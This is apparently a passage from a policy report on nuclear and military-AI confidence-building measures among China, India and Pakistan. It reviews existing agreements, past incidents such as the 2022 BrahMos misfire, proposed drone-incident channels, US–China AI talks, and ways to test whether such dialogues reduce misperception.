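Satellites can check the physical part of a promise, such as whether missiles have returned to a border area. Topychkanov's proposal for cooperative aerial monitoring, based on the Treaty on Open Skies, could use satellites instead of aircraft, so none of the three states would have to let a rival fly over its bases. Each government would receive the same images of agreed sites at the same time. Software would mark changes, and analysts from both sides would examine them before either government complained.

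This would give the two sides common evidence, which they lacked in May 2025. The software would make mistakes, but both sides would see the same mistakes and could correct them together. Shared images would not show what software a base uses, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks on AI.

A shared imaging system could cover airfields, missile silos and stretches of border road, which are hard to hide anyway, but regular images of the areas where launchers disperse could help an attacker. Delaying the images by a month would protect moving forces but make the system useless in a crisis. Choosing a supplier would also be difficult, because India might distrust images from a Chinese company and China might distrust images from an American one.

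Topychkanov considers AI-assisted verification technically feasible, but in 2020 he did not expect China, India and Pakistan to adopt it soon. The United States and Russia have since left the Open Skies Treaty, which makes it a less attractive model. Private experts could still test AI-assisted verification without government permission by buying old commercial images of a few disused airfields and comparing what each side's software finds.

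## Turning the talks into measures that work in a crisis

In a crisis, officers need procedures they can follow within minutes, however much their governments have learned about each other in peacetime talks. India and Pakistan already have several such procedures, which cover missile tests, accidents and emergency calls. None includes verification, and most date from before drones regularly crossed the border.

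### What India and Pakistan have already agreed

| Measure | Duty | Main gap | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 agreement on nuclear installations | Do not attack them; exchange lists of their coordinates every 1 January | Lists leave out new facilities and probably weapon sites | 33 exchanges in a row by January 2024 |
| 1999 Lahore memorandum | Consult on doctrine; give notice of missile tests and nuclear accidents | Left the details to later agreements | The Kargil fighting followed within months, but the memorandum led to the agreements of 2005 and 2007 |
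| 2005 missile notification | Give three days' notice before a five-day window for a ballistic missile test | Does not cover cruise missiles | Usually observed, with disputed exceptions |
| 2007 nuclear accident agreement | Report at once a nuclear weapon accident that risks fallout or nuclear war | Does not cover civilian nuclear accidents | No reported accident has tested it |
| Military operations hotline | Keep a line open between the two armies' directors of operations | Senior officers may need time to get approval for a call | Carried the ceasefire call of May 2025, by India's account |
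| Foreign secretaries' hotline | Keep a line open between the two senior diplomats | Nothing obliges either to call | No known use in a crisis |

Haleema Saadia, a Pakistani researcher, reviewed the nuclear measures for the Stimson Center in 2024. She found that India and Pakistan take each other's word that they are complying. They have no regular process for reviewing the measures, and either government could abandon one with few consequences.

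The 1988 agreement, which followed Pakistan's fears of a surprise attack on its nuclear facilities, has the best record. It entered into force in January 1991, according to *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024). India and Pakistan exchanged their first lists of nuclear facilities a year later and have continued the exchanges through every crisis since. Other routine exchanges have continued since the fighting of May 2025. On 1 July 2026 the two governments exchanged lists of prisoners under a separate 2008 agreement, according to *Pakistan and India exchange lists of prisoners* (Geo News, 2026).

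An incident in May 2025 exposed a gap in the agreement's wording. India had sent Harop loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it, to destroy radars near Sargodha in Pakistan. General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said in August 2026 that one of them had found no radar, run low on fuel and come down on the Kirana Hills, a site associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme (The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026)). The 1988 agreement prohibits actions "aimed at" damaging a nuclear installation, so an accident would probably not violate it. The lists are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan had declared the site.

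Chauhan gave his explanation 15 months after the event. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian general, agreed that India had not meant to strike the hills but said the strike had been "very, very accurate[ly]" placed, according to IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026). A Pakistani planner could take that remark as a reason to doubt that the strike was an accident.

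The missile agreement of 2005 also requires test launch sites to be at least 40 kilometres from the border and impact areas at least 70 kilometres away. The notification form, in the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2005), gives the dates and confirms that the test follows these rules, but it has no space for the missile's name. The agreement covers "land or sea launched, surface-to-surface" ballistic missiles, which leaves open whether it includes those fired from under water. India gave Pakistan no notice of a submarine missile test in 2016. Saadia also reports that neither country gives notice of tests of its shortest-range missiles.

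The agreement has probably made missile tests less alarming. During the military standoff of 2001–2002, Pakistan tested three missiles in quick succession after India moved its strike forces towards the border, and the tests alarmed India and Western governments. Neither country tested missiles after the Mumbai attack of 2008 or the Balakot crisis of 2019. That restraint ended on 3 May 2025, when Pakistan tested a short-range ballistic missile, the Abdali, four days before India's air strikes.

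The hotlines have a worse record than the lists. Each side fears that the other will use a call to deceive it, or that saying too much will expose its own forces if war follows, according to *Exploring Nuclear Risk Reduction Pathways in Southern Asia through Nuclear Responsibilities* (Spilman, Cervasio and Repussard, 2023), a report on a meeting of experts and officials held by BASIC, a London research organisation, and the University of Birmingham. In the crisis of 1986–87 over Brasstacks, a large Indian military exercise, the two sides stopped using the formal channels as tension rose.

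India and Pakistan also have measures covering their conventional forces. Under two agreements of 1991, they give notice of large exercises and keep combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from the border. In 2005 they agreed to set up a link between their coast guards, Dawn reported. That August, officials discussed their nuclear doctrines while settling the missile agreement, according to a minister's answer to the Parliament of India. A convener can cite those talks as a precedent if either government objects that doctrine is too sensitive for officials to discuss.

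### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said the next day that its air-defence centre had detected a fast-moving object near Sirsa, in northern India, at 6.43 p.m. The object turned towards Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, in Pakistani Punjab, at 6.50 p.m. Pakistan described it as unarmed, and it killed nobody.

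India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. That August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for not following its procedures. For about two days before the acknowledgement, Pakistan knew where the missile had come from and landed but had no public explanation from India. The Indian crew presumably knew at once that a missile had been launched, but how long the news took to reach New Delhi is not public.

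Saadia says India missed an opportunity when its foreign secretary did not telephone his Pakistani counterpart that day. Pakistan's foreign ministry later asked why India had not informed it immediately, which suggests that India did not send a prompt warning through the military hotline either.

The existing agreements did not clearly require a call. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. Saadia argues that Pakistan would have been better prepared if the agreement had covered cruise missiles too. Extending it might help if a planned test went off course, but India had no test to announce on 9 March.

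The 2007 agreement may not have covered the launch, because it applies to accidents relating to nuclear weapons and India presented the launch as an accident with a conventional missile. The agreement may also have lapsed by then. In 2017, the High Commission of India, Islamabad, announced that the two countries had extended it for five years from 20 February, a term that ended 17 days before the launch. Saadia still counted the agreement among the existing measures in 2024, but a convener should ask both foreign ministries whether they renewed it.

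India and Pakistan had no duty to report any weapon or military aircraft that escaped its operators' control and might cross the border, whatever it carried. Such a duty would cover a BrahMos missile launched by mistake, a Harop attack drone that lost its target and a surveillance drone that lost its radio link.

### Sahar Khan's four measures

Sahar Khan proposed four measures for India and Pakistan in March 2026. Malinda Meegoda recommended risk-reduction centres and an incidents-at-sea agreement in Topychkanov's 2020 volume. Both leave some operating details open, so the table gives one workable version of each measure, along with a wider form of missile notification.

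| Measure | Trigger | Who acts | What they send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on human control | A joint decision in peacetime | The two governments | A public promise that people will keep authority over nuclear launches |
| Drone-incident channel | A drone crosses the border, or its operators lose contact near it | Military duty officers | The drone's owner, position and course, and whether it is armed |
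| Pause-and-verify rule | An ambiguous air-defence alert | The air-defence crew | Nothing during the alert, but an account of any error afterwards |
| Restraint against nuclear command networks | A plan for a cyber operation near them | Cyber commanders and the leaders who approve their plans | Nothing after the original private understanding |
| Risk-reduction centres | A scheduled notice or an unusual event | Permanent staff | Standard notices, questions and replies |
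| Incidents-at-sea agreement | Vessels or aircraft come dangerously close | Commanders at sea | Agreed signals, then a report |
| Wider missile notification | A planned test of a cruise missile or large drone | Foreign ministries | Dates, launch area and danger zone |

The declaration should be the easiest measure to agree on, since both governments have already endorsed human control of nuclear use. Khan thinks even a declaration would clarify each side's red lines. But in a crisis, Pakistan could not check whether India was keeping its promise, so the declaration would mainly be useful as a first joint text on AI.

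Khan's drone channel would do more during an incident. She argues that existing hotlines depend on officers having time to work out who sent an aircraft and why, which they may not have if they face a swarm or false radar tracks. The channel would have its own procedures for identifying a drone's owner and calming the situation. Meegoda argues that states can hardly regulate autonomous weapons before agreeing what they are. The channel would avoid this problem because a drone crossing the border would trigger it whether a person or a computer was steering.

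The channel could fail if it carried too many messages. Khan says cross-border drone incidents are now routine, and officers who had to report every small one would soon stop paying attention. The two sides could use the channel only for drones that are above an agreed weight or near a military site. It could also fail if an armed group launched a drone, since one side might not believe the other's truthful denial.

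China and India could use the same message format on their existing military hotlines along the eastern part of their border. They would not have to discuss nuclear weapons, so China could agree without changing its position on India's nuclear status.

Under the pause-and-verify rule, air-defence crews would need a second confirmation before adding targets during an ambiguous alert. The rule works only if the pause suits the speed of the target. In two minutes, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers six kilometres, while a supersonic BrahMos missile travelling 50 kilometres a minute would cover 100. Crews could often check a slow drone safely, but a two-minute pause might leave no chance of stopping the missile. Each side should tell the other that it has a rule but keep the length of the pause secret.

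Khan suggests an informal understanding that neither India nor Pakistan will launch cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command and control. Such an understanding is more necessary now that both countries have used cyber operations in active fighting. They did so for the first time in May 2025, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, as reported in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

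Such restraint would be hard to observe. An intruder only collecting information may look the same as one preparing to disable a network, and a third country or a criminal group could be responsible. Each side would also need a list of the other's nuclear command networks to know exactly what was off limits, but that list would help an attacker. India and Pakistan could instead promise to avoid broad categories, such as communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A commander who did not know what a particular network was for might still break that promise.

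### Risk-reduction centres, ships and missile tests

Meegoda wants China, India and Pakistan to set up nuclear risk-reduction centres as part of a three-way process. The American centre, one of his two models, added cybersecurity to its work in 2013. Permanent staff who exchange routine notices would know the equipment and the usual form of a message, and would quickly notice if the other side stopped replying.

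Centres in separate capitals would give officials little chance to get to know one another. Spilman and colleagues report that participants at the 2023 meeting therefore proposed a South Asian Standing Communication Secretariat. Permanent experts from the region would work there with rotating officials from foreign and defence ministries and intelligence services to discuss worrying military movements and review existing measures. The idea draws on a US–Soviet commission that met at least twice a year to discuss compliance with the 1972 arms control agreements.

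Spilman and colleagues concede that India and Pakistan would need trust between their leaders to create the secretariat, and that leaders who trusted each other that much might not need it. They answer that leaders change, but officials who have worked together could preserve some of the trust. That is a good reason to build an institution when relations are better, but it offers no way to begin in 2026. A shared secretariat would also need a host country and diplomatic protection for its staff. Two duty desks with a tested link between them could start much sooner.

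The incidents-at-sea agreement would follow the Soviet–US model of 1972, which aimed mainly to prevent collisions. India and Pakistan had already promised in the Lahore memorandum to negotiate one. Meegoda thinks it will become necessary as navies practise with underwater swarms, and Topychkanov would extend it to autonomous weapons at sea. But an uncrewed vessel may have nobody on board to understand a signal, and a missile submarine's crew will not reveal its position to avoid a collision. The agreement could require operators to monitor their surface drones and keep a radio line open. For submarines, a general rule against dangerous manoeuvres near a detected vessel is more realistic than advance notice.

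Participants at the BASIC meeting also wanted to add uncrewed ships to the international rules for preventing collisions, a change that would not require India and Pakistan to negotiate one-on-one. Another proposal was to bring China into the 1988 ban on attacking nuclear installations. Since the ban covers civilian facilities, China might be able to join without negotiating over nuclear weapons. Participants came from eight countries, including India and Pakistan but not China, so they could not say whether Beijing would agree.

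They also proposed that India and Pakistan extend missile notification to cruise missiles, including hypersonic ones. A Pakistani diplomat told Arms Control Today in 2005 that the agreement's limits reflected reservations on both sides and that he hoped for wider commitments later. A cruise missile can turn in flight, so a notice would have to describe a danger zone instead of a simple path. A government could also announce a test as cover for an attack, so the recipient should be suspicious of anything that leaves the zone or flies outside the announced dates.

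Large drones would need a narrower rule because armed forces fly them every day. India and Pakistan could give notice of weapons tests and large drone exercises near the border, and use the incident channel for problems on ordinary patrols. Notice would help officers interpret a planned flight, but it would not cover a drone that lost contact on a routine patrol.

### A drone crosses the border

Suppose an unarmed Indian surveillance drone loses its radio link during a tense week. It is 12 kilometres from the Pakistani border and keeps flying at three kilometres a minute towards a missile base 30 kilometres inside the country. It will cross the border after four minutes and reach the base after 14. Pakistani software wrongly labels it armed. The local commander believes a decision is needed by minute 8.

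| Minute | Without the channel | With the channel and a pause-and-verify rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Indian operators lose contact and try to restore it | The same |
| 1 | They keep trying | They report the loss to the Indian duty officer |
| 2 | They tell their own commander | The duty officer sends the drone's type, last position, height and course |
| 3 | Pakistan knows nothing about the fault | The Pakistani duty officer acknowledges the message and passes it to the air-defence crew |
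| 4 | Pakistani radar detects an apparently armed drone crossing the border | Radar detects a drone that matches the message |
| 6 | The commander suspects the first aircraft of a larger attack | The crew checks a second sensor and looks for other aircraft |
| 8 | The crew fires, and missile launchers start leaving the base | The crew shoots down the drone, and the launchers stay where they are |
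| 12 | India sees the launchers moving and raises its own alert level | Pakistan confirms that it has shot down the drone |
| 40 | The directors of military operations speak, with both forces on alert | The duty officers exchange records of the incident |

Pakistan shoots down the drone in both versions. Even if Pakistan does not trust India with the safety of its base, the channel gives it a reason not to move its launchers. It also gives India a reason not to treat the loss of a drone as an attack. The message should therefore say that India will not retaliate if Pakistan shoots the drone down.

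The Indian duty officer can prevent the wider alert only if the message reaches the Pakistani crew by minute 8. Noticing the fault, sending the message and passing it on take three minutes, which leaves at most five for New Delhi to approve it. If approval takes six, the message arrives at minute 9, when the launchers are already moving. A missile like the one in 2022, which came down seven minutes after Pakistan detected it, would leave even less time. India would therefore have to authorise its duty officers in advance to send a basic report without seeking approval.

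An unanswered call can also make an attack seem more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Pakistan detects the drone before India sends any message, and its duty officer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack. The officer calls India and nobody answers. Suppose also that India would fail to answer 70 per cent of the time if it were attacking. If India normally answers 95 per cent of calls about accidents, Bayes' theorem raises the officer's estimate of an attack to 61 per cent. If India answers only half of such calls, the estimate rises to 13 per cent.

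Silence on a reliable line is thus more informative, but also more dangerous if the cause is a broken cable. The two sides would need a backup line, daily test calls and a rule that officers try both lines before treating an unanswered call as evidence of an attack. They would also need to keep the channel staffed when political relations break down.

An attacker could misuse the channel by reporting a lost drone just before sending a real strike. Pakistan should therefore keep watching for other aircraft, as the crew does at minute 6, and should never have to lower its defences because of a message. In open war the channel would probably be much less useful. In May 2025, for example, India could hardly have warned Pakistan that a Harop was out of control near Kirana Hills without revealing that it was targeting radars there.

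### Binding agreements and informal promises

Meegoda argues that confidence-building measures must be legally binding. He quotes a 1999 book edited by the American analyst Michael Krepon, which found that political commitments gave India and Pakistan "the latitude to skirt proper implementation". A binding agreement can require a ministry to staff a centre and can survive a change of leader. It also gives a duty officer clear authority to send a message that a cautious superior might otherwise delay.

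Khan thinks India and Pakistan can reduce the risks of AI without sweeping arms control agreements. Her measures are easier to start because they require the two countries to recognise that both are vulnerable, but not to trust each other deeply. Muhammad Shareh Qazi, a Pakistani political scientist, said at a Stimson event in 2024 that an arms control mechanism might be necessary but was "not desired right now", because both armed forces were modernising so quickly (Stimson Center's *Southern Asia's Security Landscape* (2024)).

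The record does not clearly support either author. India did not give notice of its 2016 submarine missile test despite a signed agreement, and in 2025 it put the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance. Informal arrangements have sometimes lasted longer than their critics expected. The 2003 ceasefire in Kashmir was not based on a treaty, and after years of violations the two armies restored it with a joint statement in February 2021. Meegoda himself warns that without progress on border disputes, even good measures could collapse "at a moment's notice".

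The kind of action a measure requires seems to matter as much as its legal status. Officials exchange nuclear lists on a fixed date, so each side knows at once if the other misses it, and neither has to believe anything new about its rival during a crisis. A hotline call requires a leader to make an unscheduled decision and then believe the person on the line. This difference helps explain why the list exchanges have continued through periods when the hotlines went unused.

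The drone channel should begin with an informal trial of a few months, using test messages and invented incidents. If the trial works, the two governments should sign an agreement that fixes who staffs the channel, which incidents officers must report and how soon. They could put wider missile notification straight into an amendment to the 2005 agreement, since radar can often show whether a missile was tested without notice. Any commitment not to interfere with nuclear command networks should probably stay informal for now, because neither government could define the protected networks in a public treaty without exposing them.

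## Judging whether the talks have reduced misperception

Funders and participants will want to know whether Chinese, Indian and Pakistani officers have fewer mistaken beliefs about each other after the talks, and whether the talks were the reason. Records of similar talks elsewhere are good on what governments agreed but poor on what officers believed before and after.

### The Vienna doctrine seminars

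From 16 January to 5 February 1990, the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe held a seminar on military doctrine in Vienna. The participants included the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact as well as neutral countries. Senior officers explained what their conventional forces were for and how they were organised. Their mandate was to build understanding through open discussion, not to propose major new confidence-building measures.

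In a SIPRI history of European confidence-building measures, Zdzislaw Lachowski lists two practical results. The states agreed to exchange information on their military budgets and to meet regularly to review how the measures were working. Eastern delegations also rejected counterattack strategies, though some had not yet had time to change their doctrines.

The second seminar, from 8 to 18 October 1991, took place after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. Delegations agreed that offensive doctrines were no longer desirable but could not settle what counted as defensive. Some of their military terms were incompatible, so participants proposed a comparative list of terms. Lachowski concludes that the seminar helped to overcome stereotypes among former enemies, though this is his overall judgement rather than a measurement of what officers believed.

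The main change in Soviet policy was under way before the seminars began, so they did not cause it. *Redefined Soviet military doctrine in perspective* describes a debate over doctrine that had been gathering pace since 1987, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced large troop cuts in December 1988, 13 months before the first seminar. The seminars gave Soviet officers a place to explain the change. They more plausibly produced the budget exchange and the review meetings, since delegates agreed on them there.

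A regional dialogue could borrow the comparative list of terms and the practice of having officers explain their own forces, but the political conditions would differ because China, India and Pakistan are all modernising their forces. Even in 1991, the United States turned down a Soviet proposal for a seminar on naval doctrine. A convener should expect each state to resist discussing the subject in which it has the greatest advantage.

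### Doctrine and a glossary among the five recognised powers

China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have met as a group since 2009 to discuss nuclear transparency and risk. In 2011 they set up a working group, led by China, on a glossary of nuclear terms. They published a first edition in 2015 and a second, the United Nations' *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2021), for a treaty conference in 2022. They have also briefed one another on doctrine. After a two-year pause, they agreed to look into explaining their doctrines at a joint public event, according to the European Leadership Network (2019), a research group in London.

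The talks clearly produced the glossary but not restraint. The European Leadership Network's *Turning down the heat* found in 2025 that all five states were giving nuclear weapons broader roles in their doctrines. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* notes that the five continued to discuss doctrine under recent Chinese and British chairs but last agreed a joint statement in 2022. Their doctrines might have hardened further without the talks, but there is no way to test this.

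China's leadership of the glossary is useful to a regional convener because Chinese specialists already know how to do this work and could bring entries from the existing text. The first edition took about four years, so a glossary for the opening meeting of a regional dialogue should contain perhaps ten terms.

### US–China talks on AI

US and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American officials came from the White House and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. They compared approaches to AI risk. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about US technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement.

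Six months later, on 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) regards such understandings as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, and notes that the arrangements the two countries made in 2026 have no means of enforcement or verification.

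The Geneva meeting may have helped bring about the statement, but the United States had already made a similar promise on its own in 2022, and China could have accepted the principle without any talks. The statement gave diplomats wording to build on. Any effect on weapons is harder to find, since Saalman reported in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

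The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue between private experts on AI and national security since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports proposals that two participants published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or its most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without a shared definition, both countries could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

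Within three weeks the two governments had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The timing suggests that the experts had some influence, and their dialogue feeds into official discussions. But officials had already planned talks on AI before the experts' proposals appeared, and neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Nor did they describe the new channel as the military hotline that Jiang wanted.

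His warning about definitions soon looked justified. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese account of the summit, which Lonergan quotes, still used "AI".

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement as covering only a "major military operation". The second version, unlike the first, might not cover software that picks a single target. Bessent also gave only the American account of the agreement.

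Which officials take part also matters. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations. China and India could similarly start with a technical session within talks they already hold.

### Whether better relations come first

Sceptics argue that CBMs follow better relations rather than cause them. Governments agree to be open when they already want less tension, so the calm that follows might have come anyway. The US–China incident channel fits this account, because the two leaders agreed on it at a friendly summit where they also extended a trade truce.

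The talks often do little to stop relations from collapsing. The five recognised nuclear powers, including Russia, issued their last joint statement in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine. The OSCE, the successor to the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, also included Russia and had decided in November 2020 to hold another seminar on military doctrine. Years of explaining doctrine did not prevent a war that the Russian government had chosen.

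The best historical reply is the Stockholm agreement of September 1986, under which European states gave notice of large exercises and accepted inspections. *Redefined Soviet military doctrine in perspective* credits it, together with the US–Soviet missile treaty of 1987, with making Soviet and Warsaw Pact forces more transparent. The agreement came more than two years before Gorbachev announced his troop cuts, so a confidence-building measure preceded much of the political change. A sceptic can answer that Gorbachev had already been in power for 18 months when it was signed, and that his policies explain both the agreement and the later change.

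India and Pakistan have continued to exchange lists of their nuclear facilities through every crisis since 1992, so good relations are unlikely to explain the practice. But the exchange shows only that a routine can survive hostility, not that either side has corrected a mistaken belief.

The objection is strong against claims that talks made two countries friendlier, but much weaker against claims that a briefing corrected officers' beliefs about a particular system. In the second case, an organiser can question the officers the day before the briefing and the day after, which leaves little time for relations to change.

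To detect slower effects, a convener could stagger the meetings. It might start the India–Pakistan series six months before the China–India series and ask both groups the same general questions about AI from the beginning. If both groups' answers improved equally before the second series began, news or outside events would be a likelier explanation than the talks. The comparison would be rough, since a border clash could affect only one pair of countries.

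### Tests for a funder or ministry

An Indian nuclear expert in Saalman and Topychkanov's study suggested benchmarks for progress in understanding threats to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Few diplomatic meetings have such benchmarks. A funder or ministry could use five tests, and should set the questions for them before the first meeting so that nobody can choose a flattering measure afterwards.

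| Test | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of the rival's AI | Each participant's private estimate before the first meeting, straight after it and six months later | The true answer is usually secret |
| Agreement on definitions | How participants classify ten invented systems | Participants may agree while their governments do not |
| Use by officials | Procedures, briefings or exercises that draw on a finding from the talks | Ministries keep much of this secret, and organisers like to claim credit |
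| Changes in military writing | How often service journals repeat a claim that the talks disputed | Authors may be writing propaganda, and articles appear long after the research |
| Speed of contact | Minutes from an incident to the first message between people who can act on it | Incidents are rare and differ greatly, and a fast message can be false |

Asking participants to classify hypothetical systems is a harder test of whether they share definitions than asking them to sign a glossary. One example could be a drone that chooses its own target and fires unless its operator objects within ten seconds. If half the participants think a human controls that drone and half do not, a joint statement on human control would hide the disagreement.

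To judge whether officials have used the talks' findings, a funder should ask what those officials did differently. A revised form for reporting lost drones is much better evidence than a letter thanking the organisers. Even so, an official may have wanted the new form before the talks and used the findings to justify it.

Organisers looking for changes in military writing may see the changes they hope for. To guard against this, they could list the disputed claims in advance, then ask readers who do not know whether each article appeared before or after the meetings to check the articles for those claims. They should count participants' own articles separately, because a change in those would not show that the idea had spread beyond the participants.

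An obvious baseline for speed of contact is India's accidental BrahMos missile launch in 2022, which India took two days to acknowledge publicly. A faster response to the next incident would be encouraging, but one incident cannot establish a trend. Unannounced test calls would provide many more measurements, though a duty officer who answers promptly in a quiet week may hesitate in a crisis.

Small, self-selected groups especially weaken the first two tests. People who accept an invitation probably already think talks are worthwhile, and they may give answers that please the host. A convener could ask the same questions of staff college officers who were not invited. If those officers' views differ sharply from the participants', the results are weak evidence of what the wider armed forces think.

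### Twenty participants and one briefing

In an invented example, 20 Pakistani participants privately estimate what share of Pakistan's mobile launchers India could find within a day. Five say 20 per cent, five say 40, five say 60 and five say 80. An Indian specialist then explains how camouflage and bad weather defeat image-recognition software. Afterwards, ten say 20 per cent and ten say 30.

The participants now agree much more closely. Whether they are also more accurate depends on a figure that only India might know.

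| | Before the briefing | After the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 50% | 25% |
| Average distance from the group's own average | 20 points | 5 points |
| Average error if the true share is 20% | 30 points | 5 points |
| Average error if the true share is 60% | 20 points | 35 points |

The briefing has removed most of the group's error if India can find 20 per cent of the launchers, but has made it worse if India can find 60 per cent. The participants' answers would be identical in both cases, so the organisers could not use them to tell a success from a successful deception.

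A standard formula separates agreement from accuracy:

average squared error = variance + (average estimate − true value)²

The variance measures how far the estimates spread around their own average. If the true share is 60 per cent, the average squared error is 500 + 100 = 600 before the briefing and 25 + 1,225 = 1,250 afterwards. The briefing reduced the variance, which is the first term in each sum, but increased the squared error of the average estimate, which is the second, by much more. This can happen when everyone hears the same mistaken or dishonest speaker, or when people move towards the view of the most senior person in the room.

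The organisers can partly solve this by adding questions whose answers they know. Before the meeting, they could run a commercial image-recognition program on public photographs of camouflaged lorries, then ask participants to predict its score. If a briefing makes those predictions more accurate, participants have learned something true about the technology, though not how good India's secret software is. The organisers should count an estimate that moves closer to the truth as a success even if it rises.

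Splitting the group would help show whether the briefing caused the change. The organisers could randomly choose ten participants to hear it first while the other ten hear a talk on another subject, then question everyone before swapping the groups. But with ten people in each group, this comparison would reveal only large effects. If individual changes typically vary by about 20 points, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 19 points between the groups' average changes. Repeating the exercise with new participants would give a firmer answer than further analysis of one meeting.

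### Signs that the talks are failing

The easiest warning sign to spot, when talks are not reducing misperception, is that participants keep repeating old statements. In 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", wording that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used in 1985. Governments may have good reason to repeat the sentence, but an officer learns nothing from it about how a rival's warning system works. A regional dialogue is probably failing to reduce misperception if its list of confirmed and disputed beliefs is the same after the third meeting as after the first.

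When a list stays the same, it is often because there aren't enough technical staff, and a channel can have a similar problem. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff their AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

An existing channel may also go unused when it is needed. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to take US calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. Saalman and Topychkanov warn that a hotline can itself cause miscommunication or escalation if nobody is present or authorised to act.

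Missing information is harder to interpret. When European states were expected to exchange defence plans, 22 failed to report in 1994, compared with seven for 2002. Lachowski says some of them, particularly newly formed states, were unable to meet the requirements. Before treating a missing paper as bad faith, a convener should ask whether the delegation had anyone able to write it.

Delegations may use the talks to collect intelligence. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials defend AI talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Participants in a regional dialogue are also meant to learn about each other, so asking questions is not in itself evidence of intelligence collection. The warning sign is a delegation that keeps asking for locations, response times and sensor limits but offers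 no papers of its own. Propaganda is easier to recognise, for instance when a participant publishes a rival's admission of doubt as proof of weakness.

"CBM fatigue" is the weariness that follows years of proposals with few results. Saalman and Topychkanov take the phrase from a 2021 report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, and partly blame the fatigue on long lists that nobody can act on. Signs of it include senior members sending deputies, participants reusing papers, and people asking what happened to the last set of recommendations. Another long list would make the fatigue worse, while a single reporting form that officers had tried and corrected might do more to restore interest.

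### When to stop or change the format

A convener should agree on the conditions for ending the talks before they begin, because organisers who depend on the next grant will usually find a reason to continue. Three meetings over about nine months would be enough for a first review. The reviewer should come from outside the organising institute and see the private estimates as well as the agreed record.

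Most failures call for a different format. If two meetings in a row produce the same text, the next should be an exercise instead of a discussion. If no engineers attend, the convener should postpone the sessions on AI until each side can send some. If officers miss several test calls in a month, both sides should repair the channel before taking up any new topic. If a delegation only gathers information, the talks could move to written exchanges in which both sides submit papers on the same day.

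An attack or a political crisis is a reason to postpone a public meeting, but not necessarily to break contact. Restarting talks can be slow, as India and Pakistan's long gap in structured nuclear talks shows. Two coordinators could speak once a month at little cost and arrange a meeting when the governments allow it.

The convener should stop the talks immediately if attendance puts someone at risk of arrest, or if there is good evidence that a government has used what it learned in them to plan attacks on the other side's forces. The talks should also end if a second format runs for another year without producing better estimates, anything officials have used, or a working contact. The organisers should then give both delegations the same final record, including the failed tests, so that a later convener does not start with the same proposals.
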